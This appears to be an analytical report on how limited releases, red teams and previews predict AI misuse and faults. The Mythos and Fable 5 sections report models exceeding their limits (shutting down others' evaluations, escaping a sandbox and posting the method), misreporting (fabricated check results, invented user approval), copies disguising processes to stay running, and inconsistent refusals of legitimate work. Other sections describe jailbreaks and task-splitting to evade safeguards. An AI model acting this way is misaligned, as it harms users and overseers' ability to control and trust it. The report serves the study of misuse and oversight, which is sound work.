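OpenAI's first experiment of this kind was meant to study the model itself. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August, and meanwhile gave four research groups the full model. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing seemed. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the next size down, which scored 6.72. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. The other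 two groups studied its biases and ways to detect its output.

OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But hardly anyone had been able to misuse the full version, so the lack of evidence was little guide to its risks. The Cornell result was more helpful because it suggested that withholding the full version achieved little when a public one was almost as convincing.

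### What Project Glasswing found in software

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a model as good at finding them. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

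All of these are faults in software that people wrote, so they don't count towards the share recovered. Finding them is a benefit of limited access, but not evidence that limited access reveals what is wrong with a model.

Checking the model's bug reports did measure one kind of model failure, the false alarm. Anthropic separately ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. About 9% weren't real, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Somebody had to check these reports before asking volunteers to fix anything, but partners have no such reason to check how the model handles questions unrelated to their code.

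Cloudflare did publish a finding about the model's behaviour. Its copy of Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work, even without the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, but it did so inconsistently. In one case Cloudflare describes, the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in a project, then agreed to do the same research on the same code after an unrelated change. A refusal that can disappear by accident won't stop an attacker who is trying to get round it. The finding was useful to Anthropic, which had to decide what protection a public version would need.

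### The faults that Anthropic found itself

The most alarming faults in Mythos Preview were found inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. When a researcher asked one of these versions to end a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite a specific warning to be careful. In a separate test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

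Anthropic's automated tests had given little idea of how severe this behaviour could be, because they do not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. Staff began using the model widely on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced the partner programme. Some outside pilot users also had early versions, but the incidents in the system card come from Anthropic's own testing and use.

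Anthropic says the final version is much improved but still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. It urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. Partners who followed this sensible advice were less likely to see the fault at its worst. The terms of access also restricted them to cybersecurity, so a bank's security team wouldn't learn how Mythos Preview treats someone who has started to believe it is conscious.

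The next model, Mythos 5, allows a more direct comparison between what users report and what a developer can find by reading the logs. It is the same underlying model as its public version, Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair summarises feedback from staff and outside pilot users. They complained that the model stopped complex tasks early, wrote densely and invented things, including, in rare cases, a user's approval for a risky action. Anthropic already knew something about each of these problems.

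An automated monitor that reads most of Anthropic's internal traffic found stranger failures. The model got around a network restriction while writing in its reasoning that this could count as evading security controls. It also made up the result of a security check on a software package. In one faulty set-up, copies of the model sharing a workspace shut down each other's programs and disguised their own to keep them running.

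Anthropic estimates that each of the main kinds of misbehaviour occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Someone who read 100 responses a day would need at least 100 days, on average, to see any one kind, and might not recognise it. Pilot users are good at reporting what annoys them every week, but finding behaviour this rare takes systematic monitoring.

### Testing Fable 5 before its launch

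Fable 5 depends on safeguard classifiers. When they detect a request about hacking or certain other subjects, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing's partners had spent two months with a model that had no such classifiers, so their work said almost nothing about whether these would hold. Anthropic had to test them separately, and the Fable 5 system card gives these results for hacking:

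| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Nothing |
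| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About ten days on two approaches | One difficult task and several simpler ones |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Nothing |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Nothing |

None of them found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that UK AISI had made progress towards one. UK AISI was still testing when the model came out.

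The unnamed partner and UK AISI both tested the same final safeguards. The partner tried known techniques on single requests and got nothing, whereas UK AISI developed its own technique and got answers within hours. A test that uses only known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards will resist new ones.

The private bounty is weak evidence too. By the rule of three, 2,000 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.15%, and the public bounty's rate was 0.002%. At that rate, the private testers would have had about a 4% chance of even one success. They were at least attacking the real product, but unlike real attackers, they couldn't automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it.

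In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it never said they were unbreakable. It planned to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

### Three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had expected this, since it had deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests. People had also reported several possible jailbreaks to Anthropic, which judged them harmless or minor.

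That evening the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic writes only that the government "became aware" of the report. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Commerce Department then issued the order.

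Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and the discovery didn't require millions of users. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and a large investor in Anthropic, and it was selling access to Fable 5 through its cloud service. Anthropic's account leaves out when the researchers found the bypass. If they found it before the launch, limited access had already worked, but the warning came late. If they found it afterwards, they did so as skilled professionals testing a product, which Anthropic could have invited them to do in May.

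### The dispute over how serious it was

The government's case is known mainly from officials' remarks. James (2026) reports in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had "refused" to fix the bypass after a warning. Officials worried that the models' hacking abilities would reach people who shouldn't have them, and a Chinese group had reportedly gained access. If the group did gain access, that may explain why the government chose export controls, which restrict who can use a model, over an order to repair the safeguards.

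Anthropic said on 12 June that the government's letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed as minor, already known and possible to find with other public models. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company that considers a bypass trivial might well decline to act on a spoken warning.

When Anthropic later ran the comparison properly, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because someone else might have used it on a harder target. Anthropic maintains that the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work.

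Outside opinion leaned towards Anthropic, at least on whether the ban was the right remedy. By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were urging the US to lift it, according to a headline listed beside Poireault's (2026) report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. They may still have thought the bypass needed fixing. Researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

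The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attack needs once the jailbreak is known, and how easily others could obtain the technique. As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first two criteria. A common scale would help testers and governments decide what is urgent, but several of the companies drafting it would be using it to grade failures in their own products.

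The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker could still get through by repeating the attempt, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

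### Why partners seldom look for a model's faults

Other developers now restrict their strongest models too. On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Little is publicly known about what its first users have found. If they resemble Glasswing's partners, they may find a great deal by using the model but few faults in the model itself.

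Glasswing's partners include some of the best security teams in the world, and they are accountable in a way anonymous users aren't, because Anthropic knows who they are and can withdraw their access. But their engineers have their own work to do. When the model refuses a reasonable request, the quickest response is to rephrase it and carry on. Writing up the fault takes time, and a partner that wants to keep its access may hesitate to embarrass Anthropic in public. Some partners probably report faults privately, so the published record understates what they notice.

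Amazon had more reason than most to look for failures because it was selling the model to its own customers. UK AISI had been looking for dangerous behaviour from the start, and in its July tests it caught Mythos 5 attacking an open-source project.

A developer can change this by choosing different partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June. A successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. The announcement named safety testers as a priority only for later rounds.

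A developer can also look for the faults itself in its partners' traffic. Anthropic can monitor other organisations' use much less closely than its own, according to its June system card. In the launch post, it announced that customers must let it keep all traffic from models of this class for 30 days, to help it detect new attacks and reduce false alarms. Those records could also show Anthropic where the model overstepped while a partner was focused on fixing bugs.

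## Do red teams behave like real malicious users?

Red teamers imitate malicious users, but they usually want something different from the model. Red-teaming contests award prizes for forbidden answers, so contestants try to get those. A criminal who wants, say, money or a stolen database can often get it by making requests that look ordinary.

OpenAI prepared mainly for political disinformation with GPT-3, but then encountered other misuse, including spam for dubious medical products. Outside researchers were testing GPT-3 for similar political dangers. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) examined its use for extremism, and researchers at CSET found that they could control GPT-3 better with extreme headlines than with neutral ones.

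In its 2022 essay, OpenAI admitted that it had not anticipated some of the misuse it met and had underestimated how much of the rest there would be. Spam seems to belong to the second group, since OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, which DevPath's *Navigating Risks* quotes, had listed spam and phishing among the possible misuses. OpenAI had foreseen spam but ranked it too low, which mattered because the company was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. It also found that academic safety tests often used prompts written in a different style from those people really send.

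### How the two groups differ

| | Red teamer or contestant | Real malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer that meets the organisers' definition of a failure | Money, stolen data, influence, sometimes a weapon |
| Skill | Usually good at manipulating models | Varies widely; may know the crime well and the model badly |
| Patience | As long as the programme lasts | As long as the work seems worthwhile |
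| Money | Free or subsidised access, and a prize | A budget, or somebody else's stolen account |
| Risk of being caught | None within the rules | A ban, perhaps arrest, so there is reason to hide |
| Whether the output must work | It only has to satisfy a judge | It has to work on a real victim, computer or machine |

The columns describe typical cases, and some people belong in both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while breaking into them for extortion.

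The last row may matter most. Entrants in Anthropic's classifier demo quickly learned whether an answer counted, whereas a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software had to launch the rocket to find out whether it worked. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to ask Claude why. A judge would have stopped at the first working piece of code, but the group also needed help tuning and testing it, and such requests often look like any other engineer's.

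### What caught users were doing

Early evidence on misuse came mostly from public reports. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, sorted about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by the tactics people used. Such a collection includes only misuse that somebody noticed and made public. Developers can also see what their users typed, and since 2024 they have published a good deal about it.

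Much of the misuse that OpenAI and Google describe is old-fashioned crime done faster. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, including comment spam and deceptive job offers. OpenAI's October report of the same name described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to do its existing work more efficiently and with fewer errors. By February 2026, the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) included romance scams and four covert influence operations, so the political propaganda that OpenAI had prepared for in 2020 did eventually appear. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), its May report on attackers' use of AI, states that adversaries' most common use of language models "mirrors that of standard users", such as doing research and troubleshooting.

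Malicious requests that look ordinary are hard to catch, even when the developer already knows about that type of misuse. A program called AkiraBot used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write a different marketing message for each website it spammed. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, it ran unnoticed for four months, until the security firm SentinelOne told OpenAI. OpenAI had described this broad type of misuse in 2022.

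Anthropic's clearest example is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real customers. The apps had told these customers that everyone they met was human. The studio charged them for messages and hired some real people for video calls, so that suspicious customers could check. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion product, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single exchange. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which a customer disclosed a serious illness.

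A red team that judged answers one at a time would probably have passed nearly all of them. Sampling more conversations wouldn't have helped either, because the failure was in what the studio did with the conversations. Anthropic already knew about this kind of fraud on a smaller scale, from an earlier criminal's romance-scam bot described in its August report (Anthropic, 2025).

Another user helped Russian government and defence customers buy foreign goods with both military and civilian uses. The user asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. Anthropic says these tasks seemed "individually mundane". The evidence of wrongdoing was elsewhere in the account, in briefings to the user's director that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Few bounty hunters would think to submit a request for a quote as an example of misuse.

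Splitting up a task can also defeat a safeguard that works well on direct requests. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small web-development jobs and spread them over later sessions. A test using only direct requests would have shown a 90% refusal rate, which overstates how well the safeguards worked against this user.

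### Skill matters less than one might expect

Red-teaming programmes often select people for skill, which makes sense if skill determines how dangerous a user is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined this relationship in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score. The number of attack techniques a user tried was an equally weak guide to risk.

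About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network), but these users had the highest average risk. The cyber ranges on which government institutes test models cover this later stage of an attack, so the testers were ahead of most criminals here. The criminals have been catching up. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

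These cases are good evidence that a type of misuse exists and of how people went about it, but the figures don't measure each type's share of all misuse. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic's September report covers its most notable and novel cases.

### A forbidden answer may not enable harm

A model can also give a forbidden answer that leads to no harm. The best test of this is a randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safeguard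 classifiers switched off.

The participants got objectives but no instructions. For example, they had to keep a line of human cells alive through three rounds of growth and work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

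People with AI did better on some smaller measures. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial can't rule out a slight disadvantage.

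The participants' difficulties help explain why a model's answers may not lead to results in the lab. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video. A grader that rewards detailed answers could easily pass a long protocol that would fail in the lab because it contains a wrong sequence.

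On-screen tests can give very different results from laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices answered questions and wrote code. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and their average score on one coding task from 0.17 to 0.78. The two trials set different tasks, so the laboratory setting can't explain all of the difference in results. But a developer who had only the on-screen result would have expected AI to help much more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

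Their trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline numbers. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The researchers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they tested novices with models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it could no longer offer the assurance it gave for its 2025 models, that they were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research.

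### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

The misuse reports make red teams look unrealistic, but developers don't always need realism. They should find out whether a model would help someone build a pathogen before anyone makes a real attempt. A red team can try attacks that no criminal has thought of, or that no criminal could have carried out with last year's models.

There is some evidence that it helps to build safeguards before seeing real misuse. Anthropic put strong biological safeguards on its newer models as a precaution, while the evidence that they could help with weapons was still uncertain. In May 2026, it discovered that a researcher in a country it doesn't serve had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had confined this work to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help had been mostly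 clerical. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm. But if it had waited for a case like this before building safeguards, the researcher could have had help from a much stronger model.

Real attackers also hide, so a developer that relies on them for information will learn mostly about the careless ones. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often indicate an unsophisticated user. Some attackers use stolen access keys so that their activity appears to be the rightful owner's, and one activist hacker ran a month-long campaign this way. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users often looked ordinary by the usual measures.

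Some misuse never reaches a given developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, so each company sees only part of an operation. In May, Google reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had probably used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Its analysts inferred the use of AI from the attack code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the criminals had used its own Gemini, in which case searching Gemini's logs would not have found the attack.

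For the same reason, a lack of detected misuse is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable and Mythos models in the cases it investigated. The models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, and few people could use Mythos. Or the attackers who used the models may have been better at hiding.

Attackers also learn from using a public model. An AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's abilities sent it more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its written reasoning. Most failed. This was essentially red teaming, except that the laboratory kept the results and used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. In another case, a service that gave virologists covert access to American models sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Before releasing each new version, the service's developer tested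 that such questions no longer reached Claude.

Methods then spread to other attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, and free software now provides many of the tools needed. Google's November report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes the same move from simple prompts to teams of AI agents. The original group showed others what was possible, although at least some of them would presumably have worked it out anyway.

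Limited access reduces this kind of learning but doesn't end it, because attackers also target the people with access. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had earlier tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a victim's data, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model through companies that might have access to it, but every attempt failed.

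On balance, the case for red teaming over public release is stronger where one success could kill many people, because the first real case would come too late to be useful. The case is much weaker for fraud and spam, where many people try, their methods are dull, and testers looking for something forbidden will tend to overlook them.

### Making the simulation closer

The simplest change is to give testers a goal and let them decide what to ask. A developer could challenge a team to win the trust of volunteers through a fake dating service, or to get a mock shipment of restricted parts past a customs reviewer. The volunteers would agree beforehand to some deception, and no real money or goods would change hands. Testers could spread the work over many sessions, use a competitor's model for the parts that Claude or ChatGPT refused, and choose an older model if it had weaker safeguards. Most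 bounties name the model testers must attack, but the researcher working on bird flu ended up using older ones.

Testers with a goal also need a comparison group working without AI. Hong and colleagues could measure how little AI helped only because half their participants worked without it. A fraud test with no comparison group would count every successful deception against the model, including those a competent fraudster could have carried out by telephone without AI.

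Testers should have as much time and money as the attacker they are imitating. A lone fraudster might have a week and a few hundred dollars, and might lose a day's work with each banned account. Testers imitating a professional operation need more. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' service, its operator was back within days. A test that ended at the first ban would underestimate such an operator. If testers faced no bans, they would have no reason to hide, and the developer wouldn't learn whether its monitoring could catch someone who did.

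Tests like these take a lot of time. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. The trial was still too small to settle its main question, and it was published six months after the laboratory work ended. A developer can't run such a trial for every release, but it could run one occasionally to learn how well its quicker tests predict real results, and rely on those in between.

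Red teams can draw their scenarios from misuse that has already been caught. Alongside its September report, Anthropic published new tests of weapons engineering and of locating people from scraps of information, and the report described users doing similar work. Anthropic also expanded its classifiers to cover the techniques its riskiest users favoured, because of Guru and colleagues' findings. The Iranian spyware case would also make a good test. Testers could give the model the ten direct requests, then the same project in small pieces over several sessions, and compare how far each version gets.

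Test scenarios based on caught cases over-represent people who were careless enough to get caught, so testers still need freedom to invent their own methods. These scenarios also leave out honest users whose requests look the same as malicious ones. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A safeguard that blocked all of the efforts would pass a test built only from the suspicious ones.

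## Why do opt-in previews and waitlists mispredict mass rollout?

Most people who sign up for an opt-in preview want to use the model for their own purposes, so developers see something closer to ordinary use than they do in red teaming. A preview can also be very large. Google previewed AI-written search answers for a year, and volunteers used the feature billions of times. Yet within days of Google putting these answers at the top of search results for everyone in the US, the feature was recommending glue as a pizza ingredient. By contrast, Microsoft's preview of Bing chat the year before exposed that product's most notorious fault in about a week.

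### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are short answers that Google Search generates from web pages and shows above the ordinary results. From May 2023, people in the US could sign up to try them through Search Labs, Google's programme for experimental features. In August, Google extended the preview to Japan and to India, where it worked in English and Hindi, according to 9to5Google's *Google says SGE is most liked by the youths* (2023). In September, it opened the preview to Americans aged 13 to 17, with stronger safeguards on subjects such as drugs and bullying.

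Google's September announcement, *How we’re responsibly expanding access to generative AI in Search*, also described how an answer could appear to endorse a false or offensive premise in a search, even when the linked pages were reliable. Google said it was training the model to recognise such searches.

In March 2024 Google began showing AI overviews to some people who hadn't signed up for them. Schwartz reports in *Google starts testing AI overviews from SGE in main Google search interface* that the test covered a small percentage of US traffic and that Google wanted feedback from a more general population. But Google started with searches it expected to answer well, such as how to get marks off painted walls. The test therefore included more typical users but not the full range of questions they ask.

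Google started rolling out AI Overviews in the US on 14 May. Its launch post, *Generative AI in Search*, promised the feature to hundreds of millions of people that week, and Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* noted that searchers couldn't turn it off. Strange answers soon spread on social media, including advice to use "non-toxic glue" to keep cheese on a pizza and a claim that geologists recommend eating one rock a day (BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*). Many of the screenshots were fake, but Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* reproduced a version of the rock answer.

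About two weeks after the launch, Google said it had used red teams, run the feature on samples of typical searches and tested it on a share of live traffic. But before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and almost no serious web page discusses the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, and the system presented the joke as fact. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google also saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

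Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical searches, limited its use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI answers for some searches where they hadn't helped. The marketing firm BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with an AI answer had gradually fallen from 84% to 15%, although Google told Fortune (2024) that BrightEdge's sample wasn't representative. Showing fewer answers prevents errors without making the remaining answers better. The glue advice also came back for a while, with a news article about the original mistake as its source.

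Google reported finding a content policy violation in fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced an AI answer. Violations include harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited answers, but an answer can be wrong without breaking the policy, so the figure isn't an error rate. Each unique search also counts once, however many people typed it, so the figure doesn't show how many people saw a violation.

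Google's explanation accounts for the question about rocks, but the preview had already exposed the general problem. Asking how many rocks to eat presupposes that people should eat rocks, which is the kind of false premise Google had described eight months earlier. Some failures also became public while only volunteers and the small test group had the feature. In March, Tom's Guide's *Google's new AI-powered search results include links to malware and scam websites* reported a search specialist's evidence that the answers recommended spam sites. On 6 May, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google SGE Says Drink Urine To Pass Kidney Stones Quickly* (2024) reproduced an answer that recommended drinking two quarts of urine a day. Unlike the rock question, "how to pass kidney stones quickly" is something people who are ill want to know.

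The preview revealed that the system could accept an absurd premise, but it probably missed most of the individual absurd answers. The share of failures it caught therefore depends on whether each answer counts as a separate failure. Google also launched with a new version of its Gemini model, customised for search, so some of those billions of uses were of a different model.

### Bing chat and the complaint from India

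Microsoft announced its new Bing on 7 February 2023 and let people in from a waitlist. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given its answers a thumbs up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. That description was mild, given that the chatbot had told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy. It told another reporter that he was ugly and compared him to Hitler, according to GBH (2023). Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft had capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 a day, according to O'Donnell in *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*.

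The Bing preview exposed the fault because testers were free to use the chatbot in the way that triggered it. Some talked to it for two hours, and many treated it as entertainment, a use Microsoft admitted it hadn't fully envisioned. The testers included journalists, who had a reason to probe and an audience. People also didn't need expert knowledge to recognise the failure.

A user in India seems to have discovered this failure months before Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab." On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude, and quoted it as replying, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

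The evidence for the complaint is good but incomplete. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not authenticate the chatbot's replies. Microsoft didn't comment on the exchange but confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found another user on the forum asking Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and a support agent who didn't understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then conceded that the team had apparently missed some cases. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, links to an archived copy. The complaint also dates from November, and the behaviour became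 famous only in February, so a hoaxer writing in November couldn't have copied it.

The complaint shows that a limited trial had produced a warning that Microsoft didn't notice. It doesn't prove that Microsoft had seen the February version misbehave, because Sydney ran on earlier models. OpenAI had also reportedly warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 (Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

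### How a preview differs from the public

Self-selection is the most familiar problem. People who opt into experimental features tend to be power users, as Tom's Guide's *Google is testing generative AI in its main search results* points out. They probably phrase their questions differently from other people and spot bad answers faster. Among Google's volunteers, satisfaction was highest in those aged 18 to 24, so the group's average satisfaction depended on how many young people had signed up.

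A preview may leave out some groups entirely, which is worse than having too few of them. Google's preview included no American teenagers for its first few months. It never opened in the UK, where Google went straight to testing the feature on a "small slice" of logged-in users, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI overviews launch in UK*.

Volunteers also tend to be forgiving, because they have agreed to try something experimental and expect mistakes. A volunteer who reads that urine cures kidney stones may laugh and move on, while someone who has just opened Google may not know that the answer came from a fallible new system. The same answer can therefore produce fewer complaints in the preview and more harm after launch.

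Novelty can distort a preview in either direction. People play with a new product, which is how they exposed the fault in Bing. But they may also check a new tool's answers more carefully than they will once they are used to it, so a short preview can be a poor guide to the harm caused by misplaced trust.

A launch also changes what people ask. Once the rock answer became a joke, people had a reason to look for others like it, and no sample of earlier searches would have contained the questions they invented. A large audience attracts criminals too. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews to support his claim to be an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. AI Overviews had more than 2 billion users by 2026. A fraudster would have had much less reason to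 plant false information for a few volunteers, because the intended victims probably wouldn't have seen it.

Even a representative preview can mislead a developer that measures whether people like the product, because someone who believes a false answer may be satisfied with it. Google's launch post cited more searching and greater satisfaction, and Microsoft cited thumbs-up ratings. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims in the answers and found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a searcher who doesn't open the links can't tell. Such claims were still there two years after the launch, so public use doesn't reliably remove unnoticed errors either. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, describes a court case, which is one of the slower ways a company learns of such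 errors.

### Correcting for the wrong mix of people

A developer that knows how its volunteers differ from the public can correct some of the distortion by reweighting the preview's results. Suppose a certain failure occurs once in 100,000 interactions with practised users, but once in 1,000 with newcomers because they phrase their questions less carefully. Suppose also that newcomers account for 5% of the preview's interactions but 50% of the public's.

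| Per million interactions | Preview | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Failures met by practised users | 9.5 | 5 |
| Failures met by newcomers | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 59.5 | 505 |

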